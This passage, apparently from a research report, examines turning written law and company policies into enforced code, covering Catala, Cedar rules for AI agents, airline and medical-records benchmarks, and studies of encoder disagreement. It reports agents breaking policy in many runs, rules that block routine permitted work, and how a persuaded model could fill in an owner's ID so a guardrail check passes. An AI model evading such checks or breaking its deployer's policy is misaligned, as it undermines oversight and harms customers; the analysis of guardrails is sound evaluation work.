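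For single filers the program works normally, since only the first definition yields a value. For Anna and Ben, both definitions yield a value, so the program stops with a conflict error that shows where the two definitions are. In a conventional language, a programmer might set the cap to $250,000 on one line and change it to $500,000 for qualifying couples on a later one. If somebody reorders those lines while tidying the file, the cap stays at $250,000, and the program wrongly taxes couples like Anna and Ben on $100,000 without raising an error.

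That conflict was an encoder's mistake, but others come from the written rules. Suppose the airline from the earlier sections charges $100 for a cancellation, with two exceptions: gold members pay nothing, and anyone cancelling within 24 hours of departure pays $200. A gold member cancels on the morning of the flight. An engineer who writes a chain of tests has to put one exception first, and that order decides the fee. The engineer may not notice that the policy doesn't settle which exception applies. If the encoder writes the two exceptions in Catala with equal rank, the program stops when it reaches the gold member's case, and somebody has to ask the airline what it meant.

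This advantage is limited. The compiler accepts the faulty file, and the error appears only when a case meets both conditions, so the airline may not learn of the gap until a customer is waiting for an answer. The error also appears only if the encoder left the ranking open. An engineer who assumes that gold membership comes first can mark it as an exception to the 24-hour rule, and the program will then waive the fee in every such case without an error. Under the 2021 rules, the program counts values without comparing them, so two exceptions that both gave $200 would also stop it.

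### What the compiler proof covers

Catala's compiler turns the encoder's file into default expressions, translates those into a small conventional language, and from there produces code in a language such as OCaml. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko regarded the second step as the riskiest, because conventional languages have no default expressions. Their translation uses a helper that goes through the exceptions one by one, keeps the first value it finds, and raises a conflict error if it finds a second. If it finds none, the program uses an if-then-else built from the default expression's condition and result.

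They proved this step correct in F*, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The proof shows that translation preserves types, so an expression that stands for a sum of money still does so afterwards. Translation also preserves results, meaning that if a default expression evaluates to some value, the translated code evaluates to the translation of that value.

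The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines, for a translation of roughly 100 lines. The researchers had expected each step of the original calculation to match a series of steps in the translated one, but this was false because the translated code delays evaluating each exception until the helper uses it. They proved instead that the translations from before and after each step eventually arrive at the same point.

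The theorem leaves out some features of the language and the earlier stage that builds the default expressions. The working compiler runs separately written code, which was compared side by side with the verified version.

The theorem also does not show that the code matches the law, a gap that Sergot and colleagues had already called unavoidable. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) makes the programmer responsible for matching the program to the letter and intent of the law, because the machine cannot reason about law itself.

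The section 121 encoding, as Merigoux and colleagues print it in an appendix, contains two errors. The line that should pass on the second spouse's periods of residence passes on the first spouse's instead. The program would test Anna's residence twice and never test Ben's, so the couple would get the $500,000 cap even though he moved in only a year before the sale. Correcting that line would not change the answer, because the code for paragraph (B) adds together a cap for each spouse and sets each cap at $250,000 whether or not the spouse qualifies. The total is always $500,000, which would leave the conditions in paragraph (A) with no purpose. The project may have fixed both errors since, but even a perfect compiler would have reproduced them in the compiled program.

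The Catala team has lawyers read the code as a safeguard. The researchers tested this on 18 French law students with no programming experience, who received a short introduction to the project and to section 121. The code contained a deliberate error, a reversed "less than or equal to" sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them spotted the error. The researchers called this very encouraging for a two-hour crash course, and admitted that the study lacked scientific rigour. Lawyers who know the tax code and have worked with Catala for months would presumably do better, but the researchers didn't test that.

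### The family benefits bug

The team also encoded all the French family benefits, which depend mainly on the number of dependent children, household income and where the family lives. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the finished file was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

The Catala team compared their program's results with those of the government's online simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences. The simulator did not handle children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, 365 lines of Python available through the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the programmers had missed article L755-12, which exempts single-child families in France's overseas territories from the income cap. The code therefore applied the cap to these families by mistake. The maintainers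 corrected it after the team reported the problem.

The abstract calls this a bug in the official implementation, but the error was in the code of the public simulator, and the paper does not show that the agency paying the benefits made the same mistake. The test cases had all agreed, and the bug was found only when people who had just worked through every article read the other team's program.

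### Unnoticed choices in housing benefits

A harder test was to compare an encoding with a system that an agency uses to pay people. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried this, since most encoded law that no agency had automated. French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. The national family benefits fund (CNAF) calculates them with a program called CRISTAL, which dates from around 1997, and with a newer system built on a commercial Oracle product.

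For *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the source code with the law, but the published CRISTAL code, written in COBOL, was unreadable in practice, and CNAF had not published the Oracle code. So they wrote their own version from the legal texts. A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours to turn 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of Catala, and legal research and other tasks took another 120 hours. They also interviewed ten officials in the ministries that write the rules.

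By writing their own version, the team learned where the law leaves choices to the programmer, and they could then look for such choices in CNAF's application forms. One form requires a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier. Another choice simplified the description of the applicant's family in a way that might confuse people. In a third, CNAF seemed to have settled a borderline case between two types of housing benefit in the applicant's favour, perhaps without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". Without CNAF's code, the team could only guess at the reasons for these choices, and CNAF's IT department hardly replied to them.

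The legal texts contained mistakes too. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures needed for the calculation. The team reported both, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. The team treats such errors as a normal part of rule-writing, and an encoder who assumes the text is always right will sometimes reproduce them.

The interviews showed that public-works engineers, not lawyers, write the housing ministry's calculation rules. If CNAF says it cannot implement a rule, the ministry rewrites it. The ministries that supervise CNAF have no access to its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. CNAF also chooses the improvement targets that these ministries set for it. A company's legal department would be in a similar position if only the engineers could read the rules in the company's policy engine.

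### Adoption, and a warning

French agencies have a great deal of old code to replace. Merigoux counted 6.9 million lines of COBOL at CNAF in 2022, 1.3 million lines of Java for unemployment benefit, and about 100,000 lines in one of the tax administration's income-tax programs. Catala's designers tried to make the change easier by having the compiler produce ordinary source code in other languages, which an agency can insert into its existing system.

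By March 2026 Catala had reached the trial stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two completed proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax administration. It mentions no agency that uses Catala to pay benefits or collect tax, although an award announcement would be an obvious place to mention one. Research on the language has moved faster than its adoption, and includes attempts to have language models write Catala code.

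The online book that introduces Catala urges caution in automating "anything else than tax or social benefits computation", because automatic enforcement affects the rule of law and the rights of the people subject to it. It says that lawyers should decide what the program does and that a public service should encode every situation in the law, since a program that handles only simple cases leaves people with complicated ones worse off. It also recommends other tools for building a basic help chatbot. An airline's refund rules look a little like a benefits calculation when they depend on dates and fares, but not when they depend on "exceptional circumstances".

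## How are written policies turned into enforced rules for AI agents?

The people who encoded the British Nationality Act and section 121 read the text and wrote the code themselves. A company that deploys an AI agent can now have a language model write the first draft of the code, a technique known as autoformalization. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that does this. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can describe a rule in ordinary language and the service converts it to Cedar, a language AWS designed for rules about who may do what.

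Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe a similar pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* and print the resulting rules, so outsiders can check them. They test it on an agent that reads and updates electronic medical records. All three work for Sondera, a company that markets software for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

### From policy text to Cedar rules

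The pipeline starts from the agent's instructions, the written policy and descriptions of the agent's tools. An ordinary program turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the actions the agent can take and the kinds of information a rule may mention. This step corresponds to choosing the vocabulary in legal encoding. The Better Rules team in New Zealand chose its vocabulary by modeling the concepts in each law, while Sadri worked by trial and error, rewriting her rules when a later section needed dates. A schema stops the model from referring to a tool that doesn't exist. But because the schema comes from the tools, somebody has to add any concept that the policy relies on and the tools don't record.

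A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then drafts the rules, the role Sadri had in the summer of 1983. A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid", states which users, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. If a permit rule and a forbid rule both apply, the forbid rule wins. Each forbid rule in the medical set also has a tag naming its source. For about half of them, the source is a section of the policy, so that half largely follows the policy's structure. The rest come from lines of code in an existing program.

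The rule set begins with a single rule that permits everything, and the forbid rules take actions away. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the opposite approach in AWS's own product, where the engine blocks every tool call that no rule permits. An action that nobody considered when writing the policy is therefore allowed by default in the first design and blocked by default in the second.

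Next, a deterministic checker tests the draft. It looks for syntax errors, references to things outside the schema, and rules that contradict each other or have no effect. If it finds a problem, it sends the error back to the model, which can try again up to three times. In AWS's example of what such a checker catches, a rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum. The author meant "or", and because no customer has two tiers, the rule can never permit anything. A human reader or a set of tests could easily miss that mistake. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a similar checker for another policy language, warns that an AI-written policy may fit the existing tests and still fail in production.

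The checker fills the role of Catala's compiler. Cedar's tools can find some clashes between rules before the rules go live, not only when a case triggers them. But a Cedar engine blocks the action when rules clash, whereas a Catala program would stop, so if the checker misses a clash, people may never learn that the policy was unclear.

Neither tool can check whether a rule matches the meaning of the policy text. The Catala project gave that job to lawyers, while Mondl and colleagues use two further model calls, a judge and a verifier, to compare the rules with the policy using a scoring guide. Both calls use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the drafter, so they may repeat its misreadings. This kind of review is probably hard for people too, since most of the law students who were ready to certify a piece of Catala code had missed its planted error, but Mondl and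 colleagues report no comparable test of their judge. Their paper is also inconsistent about the judge's power. In a diagram, the loop ends when the rules pass both reviews, but in the text, the deterministic checker's verdict is decisive.

Finally, a policy engine outside the model applies the finished rules to each tool call. In 1983 the Prolog system applied the rules, but it gave its answer to a person, who could ignore it.

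### "A flight already flown"

The airline rule from the first section comes from *τ-bench*, a test that many researchers use. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and gave an agent a written policy and a set of tools, including cancel_reservation, which cancels a booking. The policy bars the agent from helping if any portion of the flight has already been flown. Yao and colleagues built some of the policy's restrictions into the booking software and left others, including this one, to the agent. As a result, the agent can cancel a flown flight, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) observed in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy in the successor test, τ²-bench, contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation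 rules.

Modeled on the medical rules, a Cedar version would look roughly like this:

```
@source("airline policy, cancellations")
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    context.tool == "cancel_reservation" &&
    context.session.any_flight_flown == true
};
```

The words in the first brackets mean that the rule applies to any user, action and resource. The two conditions are the atoms. The engine can settle the first by looking at the tool call. It can't settle the second that way, because the agent supplies only a reservation number when it cancels, and Cedar keeps no memory of earlier events. In the medical system, separate code goes through the record of the session before each decision and works out values such as this one. For the airline, that code would have to:

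1. take the reservation number from the tool call;
2. find the reservation and list its flights;
3. decide for each flight whether it has flown;
4. set the value to true if at least one has.

Most of the interpretation happens in steps 3 and 4. Step 4 depends on the word "any", but Hong and colleagues also quote the rule as "If flights are flown", which leaves open whether one flown leg is enough. Step 3 needs a flight status or a clock, and the clock can be wrong. In τ-bench the time is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so an engine that read the real time in 2026 would treat every flight that month as departed and block every cancellation. The Cedar rule would look the same in all these cases. The pipeline's two reviews cover the Cedar rules but not the code that supplies their inputs, so both could miss an error in that code.

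Someone also has to decide which sources of facts the code should trust. The safest source is one that neither the customer nor the model can alter. In an AWS example, a discount depends on the customer's membership tier, which comes from the login token, and on the quantity ordered, which comes from the model's tool call. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts from tool results and from what the user typed, but never from the model's claims. The choice of source matters most when a customer is persistent. In one scenario in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a customer who booked by accident starts calling it a "change of plans", but this doesn't affect eligibility, which depends on the reservation record. In a similar case in *LedgerAgent* (2026), the model proposes to cancel a basic-economy booking, the gate reads the stored fields and blocks the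 call, and the agent keeps to the policy when the customer demands that a supervisor overrule it.

Some guardrails rely on the model more than they appear to. Hong and colleagues added a user number to the ticket cancellation tool so that software could check that the ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. But the model fills in that number. If a caller persuades the model that he is the owner, it may supply the owner's number and the check will pass, unless another check has already established who is calling.

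When a value is missing, as with the abandoned infant in the Nationality Act, the encoder has to choose whether to block the action or let it through. Mondl and colleagues' rules do both. Two of them require the user to confirm before the agent changes a record, and both check the same true-or-false value. One blocks the change if the value is false, and the other blocks it unless the value is true, so when the value is missing, the first lets the change through and the second stops it. A comment in the code shows that the stricter wording was deliberate. Most of the other rules that depend on the session let the call through when information is missing. The paper calls the system "fail-closed", meaning that it blocks the agent if the engine hits an error, but a missing value that the rule has allowed for isn't an error.

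The checker would also accept the airline rule with "true" changed to "false". That version has correct syntax and contradicts nothing, but it would block customers with upcoming flights from cancelling and let the others cancel. Only a person or model that compared the rule with the policy would notice the error.

Models can write the fact-finding code too. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model writes one Python function for each tool that changes data. The function reads every earlier lookup in the conversation and reports any violation that those records prove. On airline tasks held back for testing, one round of changes cut the share of correct calls that the code wrongly flagged from 11.3 to 1.4 percent. Few of these projects measure such false alarms, which result from badly defined atoms.

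### What the block rates measure

Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs rather than on a live agent. The runs came from MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks, under three conditions that Hong and colleagues had used. Agents either composed their own web requests ("raw"), used eight purpose-built tools ("baseline"), or used those tools plus hand-written checks ("guardrail"). There were 300 ordinary tasks and 50 adversarial ones, in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy.

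In four of the six combinations, the Cedar rules blocked every run in which the agent tried to write to a record. In the other two, they blocked 79 of 84 such runs (94 percent) and 85 of 86 (99 percent). Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks, which implement 23 of its 88 requirements.

However, a single rule that forbade all writing would have scored 100 percent in every row, because the measure counts every block as a success. To find out whether the translation is correct, somebody would have to check whether the policy prohibited what the agent did in each blocked run. Hong and colleagues state that none of the 300 ordinary tasks probes for violations. These are routine jobs such as ordering a medication, and rules that stop almost all of them may enforce a strict policy faithfully or may reflect a misreading of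 it. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers faced with overly narrow rules will switch the protection off, but their evaluation does not measure whether the agent could still do its work.

Their appendix breaks down the blocks by rule. The two confirmation rules fired most often, 416 times each. The counts match because both rules test the same value, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest turn. Some lower-ranked rules don't come from the policy. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy extra checks from the source code of Hong and colleagues' server, and tagged them separately. These rules account for 917 of the 2,758 firings, about a third, so the block rate partly measures how well a model copied code into Cedar, which is a different task from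 translating a policy.

Some of the rules changed when they were copied into Cedar. The original server checked that a patient existed in its database before it accepted a new record. A replay has no live database, so the Cedar rule blocks the agent unless it has already looked the patient up during the session. An agent that writes to a real patient's record without a lookup therefore passes the original check but fails the Cedar rule. The Cedar rule fired 175 times.

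Two of the paper's general claims don't match its own tables. It describes the Cedar block rate as consistently higher than the violation rate that Hong and colleagues found, but the block rate is lower in both raw conditions, at 30 percent against 39 on the ordinary tasks and 72 against 78 on the adversarial ones. It also states that the rules can't block a run in which the agent never tries to write. Yet the rules blocked 173 of the ordinary baseline runs, and in 94 of those the agent never tried to write. Several rules could have caused those 94 blocks, including one that forbids further tool calls after a tool returns an error and one that forbids requesting more than 50 records at once.

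The printed rules also show that translation errors can get past the checker. The policy allows an agent to mark an order urgent only if the user asked for that. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version of the rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked. The corrected rule rejects the priority "stat", the hospital term for immediate, unless the user expressed urgency. But one copied rule rejects any service request, such as an order for a test, whose priority is something other than "stat". An agent that places a routine order and fills in the priority field therefore breaks a rule whatever it enters. The checker passes both rules because each is consistent on its own and the two together still allow some orders.

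The allergy rule requires the user to confirm an allergy review before the agent prescribes anything. The code tests for this by looking for words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none" in what the user has typed, so a doctor who answered "none" to some other question would apparently count as having confirmed the review.

Yu and colleagues, who also work for a company, replayed recorded runs for the opposite purpose. They took runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task and counted how often their rules would have refused it, since such a refusal is probably a mistake. On their development data, they found that one rule, as applied to one tool, would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls. Their deterministic checker also looks for structural faults that make a rule unusable, and it repaired or rejected 37 percent of the rules a model had drafted from the airline policy. In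 the clearest example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past it.

In live tests, the gate cut violations from 66.3 to 2.6 percent of data-changing calls by an airline agent based on a small open model, and the agent completed more tasks. The researchers counted violations against their own hand-written encoding of the policy, so the figure measures agreement between two encodings made by the same team. The number of violations also fell partly because the agent made fewer such calls, 116 compared with 353 before.

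### How much of a policy can a rule capture?

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked more broadly how much of what people want from agents could become enforced rules. They reviewed 80 published tests of agent security and safety. In 85 percent of them, the agent was given either no policy (49 tests) or only broad goals (19 tests), such as refusing anything "unsafe" without an explanation of the word. Only seven tests stated requirements that could be checked against the agent's actions. Two of those seven stated them only for individual tasks, and the other five had general rules but all concerned agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. The remaining five of the 80 tests were unclear.

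A test without a written policy can still be useful. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether a model refuses to forge a passport without being told to refuse. But an encoder needs a written policy to work from. Hong and colleagues tried to infer policies from the tests of narrow agents that lacked them, and gave up because the expected answers conflicted. In one test of a sales assistant, the agent was supposed to refuse to say whether a customer lead was qualified in one task, and to answer nearly the same question in another.

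The second study sorted the requirements in three policies by hand. It counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could check it.

| Policy | Relevant requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74 percent) |

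Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 (95 percent), most often validating a tool call against the database before carrying it out, as in the flown-flight rule. The other five, all medical, needed more complex methods that track the order of events or the movement of information.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) finds that a checker that sees only the tool call's arguments cannot check 29 of the 43 requirements in the same airline policy. This is compatible with the count from Hong and colleagues, who allow the code to look things up. *PolicyGuard*'s figure shows how often such lookups are needed. Most of the work in enforcing an airline's policy is therefore probably in supplying the facts, as it was for the flown flight.

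The 74 percent needs some care because it includes a medical policy generated by machines. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements and derived another 38 from an automated hazard analysis. They wanted to keep their own preferences out of the policy, and they acknowledge that hospitals might write something different. Without the medical policy, the share rises to 59 of 69, or 86 percent. But the airline policy isn't typical of a company's either. Yao and colleagues designed the original version to be as simple as possible and rewrote each task until the policy allowed only one outcome. Like the researchers who picked the British Nationality Act partly because it had no case law yet, they chose a text that suited their method. Mondl and colleagues also used the medical policy, so their pipeline had a model translate rules that another model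 had written when asked for verifiable ones.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce were of four kinds:

- Style, such as a medical assistant keeping a neutral tone.
- Not making things up, since code can't easily tell whether a statement has support in the conversation.
- Following a procedure within the conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip.
- Common-sense judgement, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

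Mondl and colleagues ran into the same limit. Four of the eight sections of the medical policy have no Cedar rules because they concern how the agent presents itself, reasons or talks. A policy engine acts on tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving a customer wrong information in a chat message.

In the third study, Hong and colleagues turned the enforceable rules into hand-written checks. They ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without the checks, and included the full policy in the agent's instructions both times. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 to 78 percent of runs. On the airline tasks, the share fell from 52 percent with GPT-4o to 20 percent with GPT-5, and newer models may do better still. With the checks, the share fell to zero everywhere, but this was bound to happen because the same checks both blocked violations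 and counted them.

The more informative result is that the agents finished at least as many tasks with the checks as without them:

| Tasks and model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36 percent | 48 percent |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68 percent | 70 percent |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 59 percent | 72 percent |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59 percent | 67 percent |

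The two airline differences could be due to chance, since each comparison used only 50 tasks. The other two differences are statistically significant, but the medical gain shrinks to three points and is no longer significant when the comparison is with agents that composed their own web requests. So the checks did no visible harm and sometimes helped. After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked call returned a message explaining which requirement the agent had broken, and the agent often found a permitted way to finish the job. This works only if the agent may try again. Mondl and colleagues' rule against further tool calls after an error could prevent that if the system counts a blocked call as an error.

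## Do different encoders produce the same rule?

Fariba Sadri encoded the British Nationality Act alone, and Mondl and colleagues had one model draft their Cedar rules, so neither project could show how many choices a second encoder would have made differently. Testing that requires giving the same text to several encoders who cannot consult one another. Researchers have seldom done so, and their experiments have been small.

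### Three encoders and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2020 on the Australian Copyright Act 1968. The participants were three research assistants with legal training who had already worked together on a larger encoding project.

They wrote their rules in Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. The defeasible part works much as it does in Catala, except that the encoder ranks the rules in a separate statement. In simplified form, the exception for research might look like this:

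```
general:  copies_work & ~has_licence => infringement
s40:      fair_dealing & for_research => ~infringement
s40 >> general
```

The sign ~ means "not", and the last line makes section 40 the stronger rule. If the encoder leaves out that line and both rules apply, the logic yields no conclusion about infringement, whereas a Catala program would stop with an error.

The deontic part lets an encoder mark an atom as obligatory, permitted, forbidden or exempt, so [O]credit_author means that somebody must credit the author, whether or not anyone does. A program can then represent both a duty and its breach. Ordinary Prolog rules have no such marker, which is why Kowalski's prohibition on the minister, written as an ordinary rule, made a violation look like compliance.

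In the first week, each assistant had up to seven and a half hours to encode four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked in separate files and could not talk to one another. The researchers told them to leave out court decisions. At the start of the second week, the three met online for two hours and wrote a shared list of key atoms. Each then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright in a work consists of, which works have it, and what infringes it. They could consult the shared list but not change it.

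A program compared the files two at a time. For each pair, it divided the number of atoms the files shared by the average number of atoms in the two files. If one file had 40 atoms and the other 60, and they shared five, the similarity would be 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent. The program scored the rules in a similar way. The researchers then edited the files by hand to make capital letters and tenses consistent, drop words such as "the" from the names of atoms, and repair rules that would not run. They ran the comparison again on the edited files.

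| Average similarity | Week 1, no shared atoms | Week 2, shared list of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27 percent | 57.64 percent |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62 percent | 84.86 percent |
| Rules, as submitted | 0 percent | 1.01 percent |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85 percent | 38.72 percent |

Witt and colleagues emphasise the rise from 4.27 to 57.64 percent, but some of that rise was inevitable because everyone started from the same list in the second week. The first week is better evidence of how encoders work independently. Tidying alone raised the similarity of atoms about ninefold that week, so much of the original disagreement was about what to call things. Rules are a harder test than atoms, and fewer than two in five matched even with a shared vocabulary and tidied files.

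Encodings that differ in their text can still give the same legal answer. For example, an encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and the program counts those as different. Witt and colleagues did preliminary tests of the encoded rules against selected court decisions, but they do not report how often the three encodings would have decided a case differently.

Some of the differences would matter. One section gives the copyright owner control over commercial rental of a literary work reproduced in a sound recording, unless the work is a computer program. One encoder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line ranking the exception higher. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound. But in this logic a rule applies only when somebody has established all its conditions,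 so the two versions seem to give different results when nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program. The single rule gives the owner no right, while the general rule does, because nothing has triggered the exception. The abandoned infant example raised the same problem, and these two encoders settled it in opposite ways, probably without noticing.

The assistants also differed in how finely they divided the text. One made "research or study" a single atom, and another made separate atoms for research and for study. An Australian court had considered the two words separately in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, so the combined atom risks losing a distinction that judges draw. The assistants were following their instructions in ignoring that case. The Act also lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research is fair. One of the three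 assistants encoded them as ordinary atoms rather than obligations, so its version doesn't record that anyone has to consider them.

Agreeing on atoms did not remove the harder problems of interpretation, which Witt and colleagues sort into several kinds:

- Vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. The assistants marked these with an asterisk and a note that a person must decide.
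- Unclear sentence structure. One paragraph refers to "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to work backwards to find out which work that is.
- Lists that are not complete. In deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, a court must consider three listed matters, but the word "include" lets it consider others. A program that tests only those three closes a list that parliament left open.
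- Links to other texts. Most sections depend on the Act's definitions, and many also depend on court decisions.
- Facts that nobody can determine in advance, such as whether a particular news report acknowledged its source well enough.

Three participants are enough to show that trained people with a shared background, a shared language and a short text can still write visibly different rules, but too few to show how common this is. Witt and colleagues point out that the sections differed between the weeks, so the two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. As they argue, the change of sections rules out familiarity with the text as the cause of the improvement. However, the second set may have been easier to encode alike, and everyone had another week's practice with Turnip. The three participants were also colleagues, and strangers would probably have agreed less.

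### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) note in *Code-ifying the Law* that hardly anyone had tested the standard advice for avoiding errors in legal software, which is to choose a clear law and put a lawyer on the team.

Few laws are clearer than a speed limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of one, and gave them real speeds from a sensor in a car (Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog). Conti and Hartzog presented the experiment at Stanford Law School in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

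On a 66-minute drive with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. An article from Boston University reports that a group told to implement the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for that drive, about one every eight seconds, while a group told to implement the intent of the law issued one.

The programmers could easily compare a speed with 55, but they struggled because a police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, while the sensor supplied a continuous stream. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that they had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a run of such readings was one offence, and whether a longer run was worse. Suppose the car does 57 for half a minute and the sensor takes a reading every second.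 One programmer might issue 30 tickets, another might issue one, and a third might issue none by allowing a margin of a few miles per hour, as many officers would. The 55 limit doesn't settle these questions because its drafters could leave the counting to the officer.

The contrast between 498 and one exaggerates how much encoders disagree when doing the same job, because the two groups had different instructions. Yet a company could easily give an engineer either instruction, or neither. Suppose an airline lets its agent refund up to $200 without approval, and a customer asks for three refunds of $90 on one trip. An engine that checks each tool call separately will allow all three, while one that adds them up will stop the third. A human supervisor would probably have noticed the total without a rule.

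The student programmers did not trust what they had built. When the researchers asked whether they would want it to monitor their own driving, they overwhelmingly said no.

### Adding a lawyer

Escher and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested the other half of the advice. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that contained both precise and open-ended provisions. Each team had to build a tool that asks ordinary people about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. Five of the teams were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students with web programming experience, and the legal experts were senior law students. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages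 and successive versions of the code.

Most of the finished tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to make the law look stricter than it is. The teams with a legal expert had the same problems. Escher and colleagues say this happened because the lawyers and computer scientists reasoned about the statute differently and had no method for combining their approaches. The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their work.

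The study's legal experts had not yet qualified, and the teams had little time and no training in each other's subject. Escher and colleagues reply that many real projects run under similar conditions. The Catala team worked differently on housing benefits, with a lawyer and a programmer spending 50 hours together using a language meant for both of them, but nobody has compared the two arrangements directly. The study is therefore good evidence that adding a lawyer is not enough, though it can't show much about what a well-prepared pair could do.

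The direction of encoders' errors matters as much as their number. If encoders made mistakes at random, a company could find most of them by hiring several encoders and checking where their rules differed. Escher and colleagues cite one failure of this kind, in which Colorado's benefits system asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term that appears nowhere in the law or the official guidance. Another encoder would be very unlikely to invent the same question. But if separate teams all lean towards the harsher reading, their rules may agree and still be wrong.

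### Language models as encoders

A company that uses a language model to draft its rules can generate more encodings at almost no cost. How well each one scores depends heavily on what researchers measure.

Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested models on French law, using Catala code that lawyers and programmers had already published. The collection covers housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. Each item pairs one provision with its human translation, and 89 items served as the test. The models also received definitions of the variables used in the human code, so, like the Australian assistants in the second week, they began with some of the vocabulary already settled.

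GPT-4.1 had probably seen little Catala. It wrote syntactically valid code for 2.2 percent of the provisions when given no examples and for 88.8 percent when given sixteen. The researchers also trained smaller open models on 416 examples, and the best result was 93.3 percent. They shuffled the provisions before dividing them into training and test sets, so the training examples probably included close matches to some test provisions, such as an earlier version of the same article.

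Valid syntax doesn't show that code has the right meaning, so Pietromatera and Holzenberger scored how closely each translation resembled the human one. On their main measure, which compares wording, structure and the way values pass between variables, the best model scored 61.2 percent. Like the string comparison in the Australian experiment, this measure can penalize code that means the same thing but is written differently. One model lost marks for writing that a rule applied up to and including 30 April, where the human code had "before 1 May". The researchers did not run the code on test cases, because the few available tests work only on whole programs.

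The examples of errors are more informative. In one, the model left out an exception that began with the French for "except in the case of", added a start date that was not in the provision, and produced invalid code. In another, the human code applied an amount of €8,181 until the end of September 2023, but the model's code applied it until the end of December, so a benefit calculated for November would use the wrong figure without raising an error. Several of the wrong dates had no source in the provision, so the model made them up. A lawyer would have looked for the later order that replaced the amount.

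Pietromatera and Holzenberger suggest that the output could save effort for a lawyer and a programmer who check it together, but they do not claim that it is usable as it stands. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may well do better.

Researchers can measure errors of meaning directly in fields where somebody has written down the right answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. It reports that leading models write valid formulas more than 90 percent of the time when they translate requirements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Its starkest figures come from a test in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into the standard language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid code 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its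 translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. A program that checks an agent's plan against a wrong translation can report that the plan is safe when it isn't.

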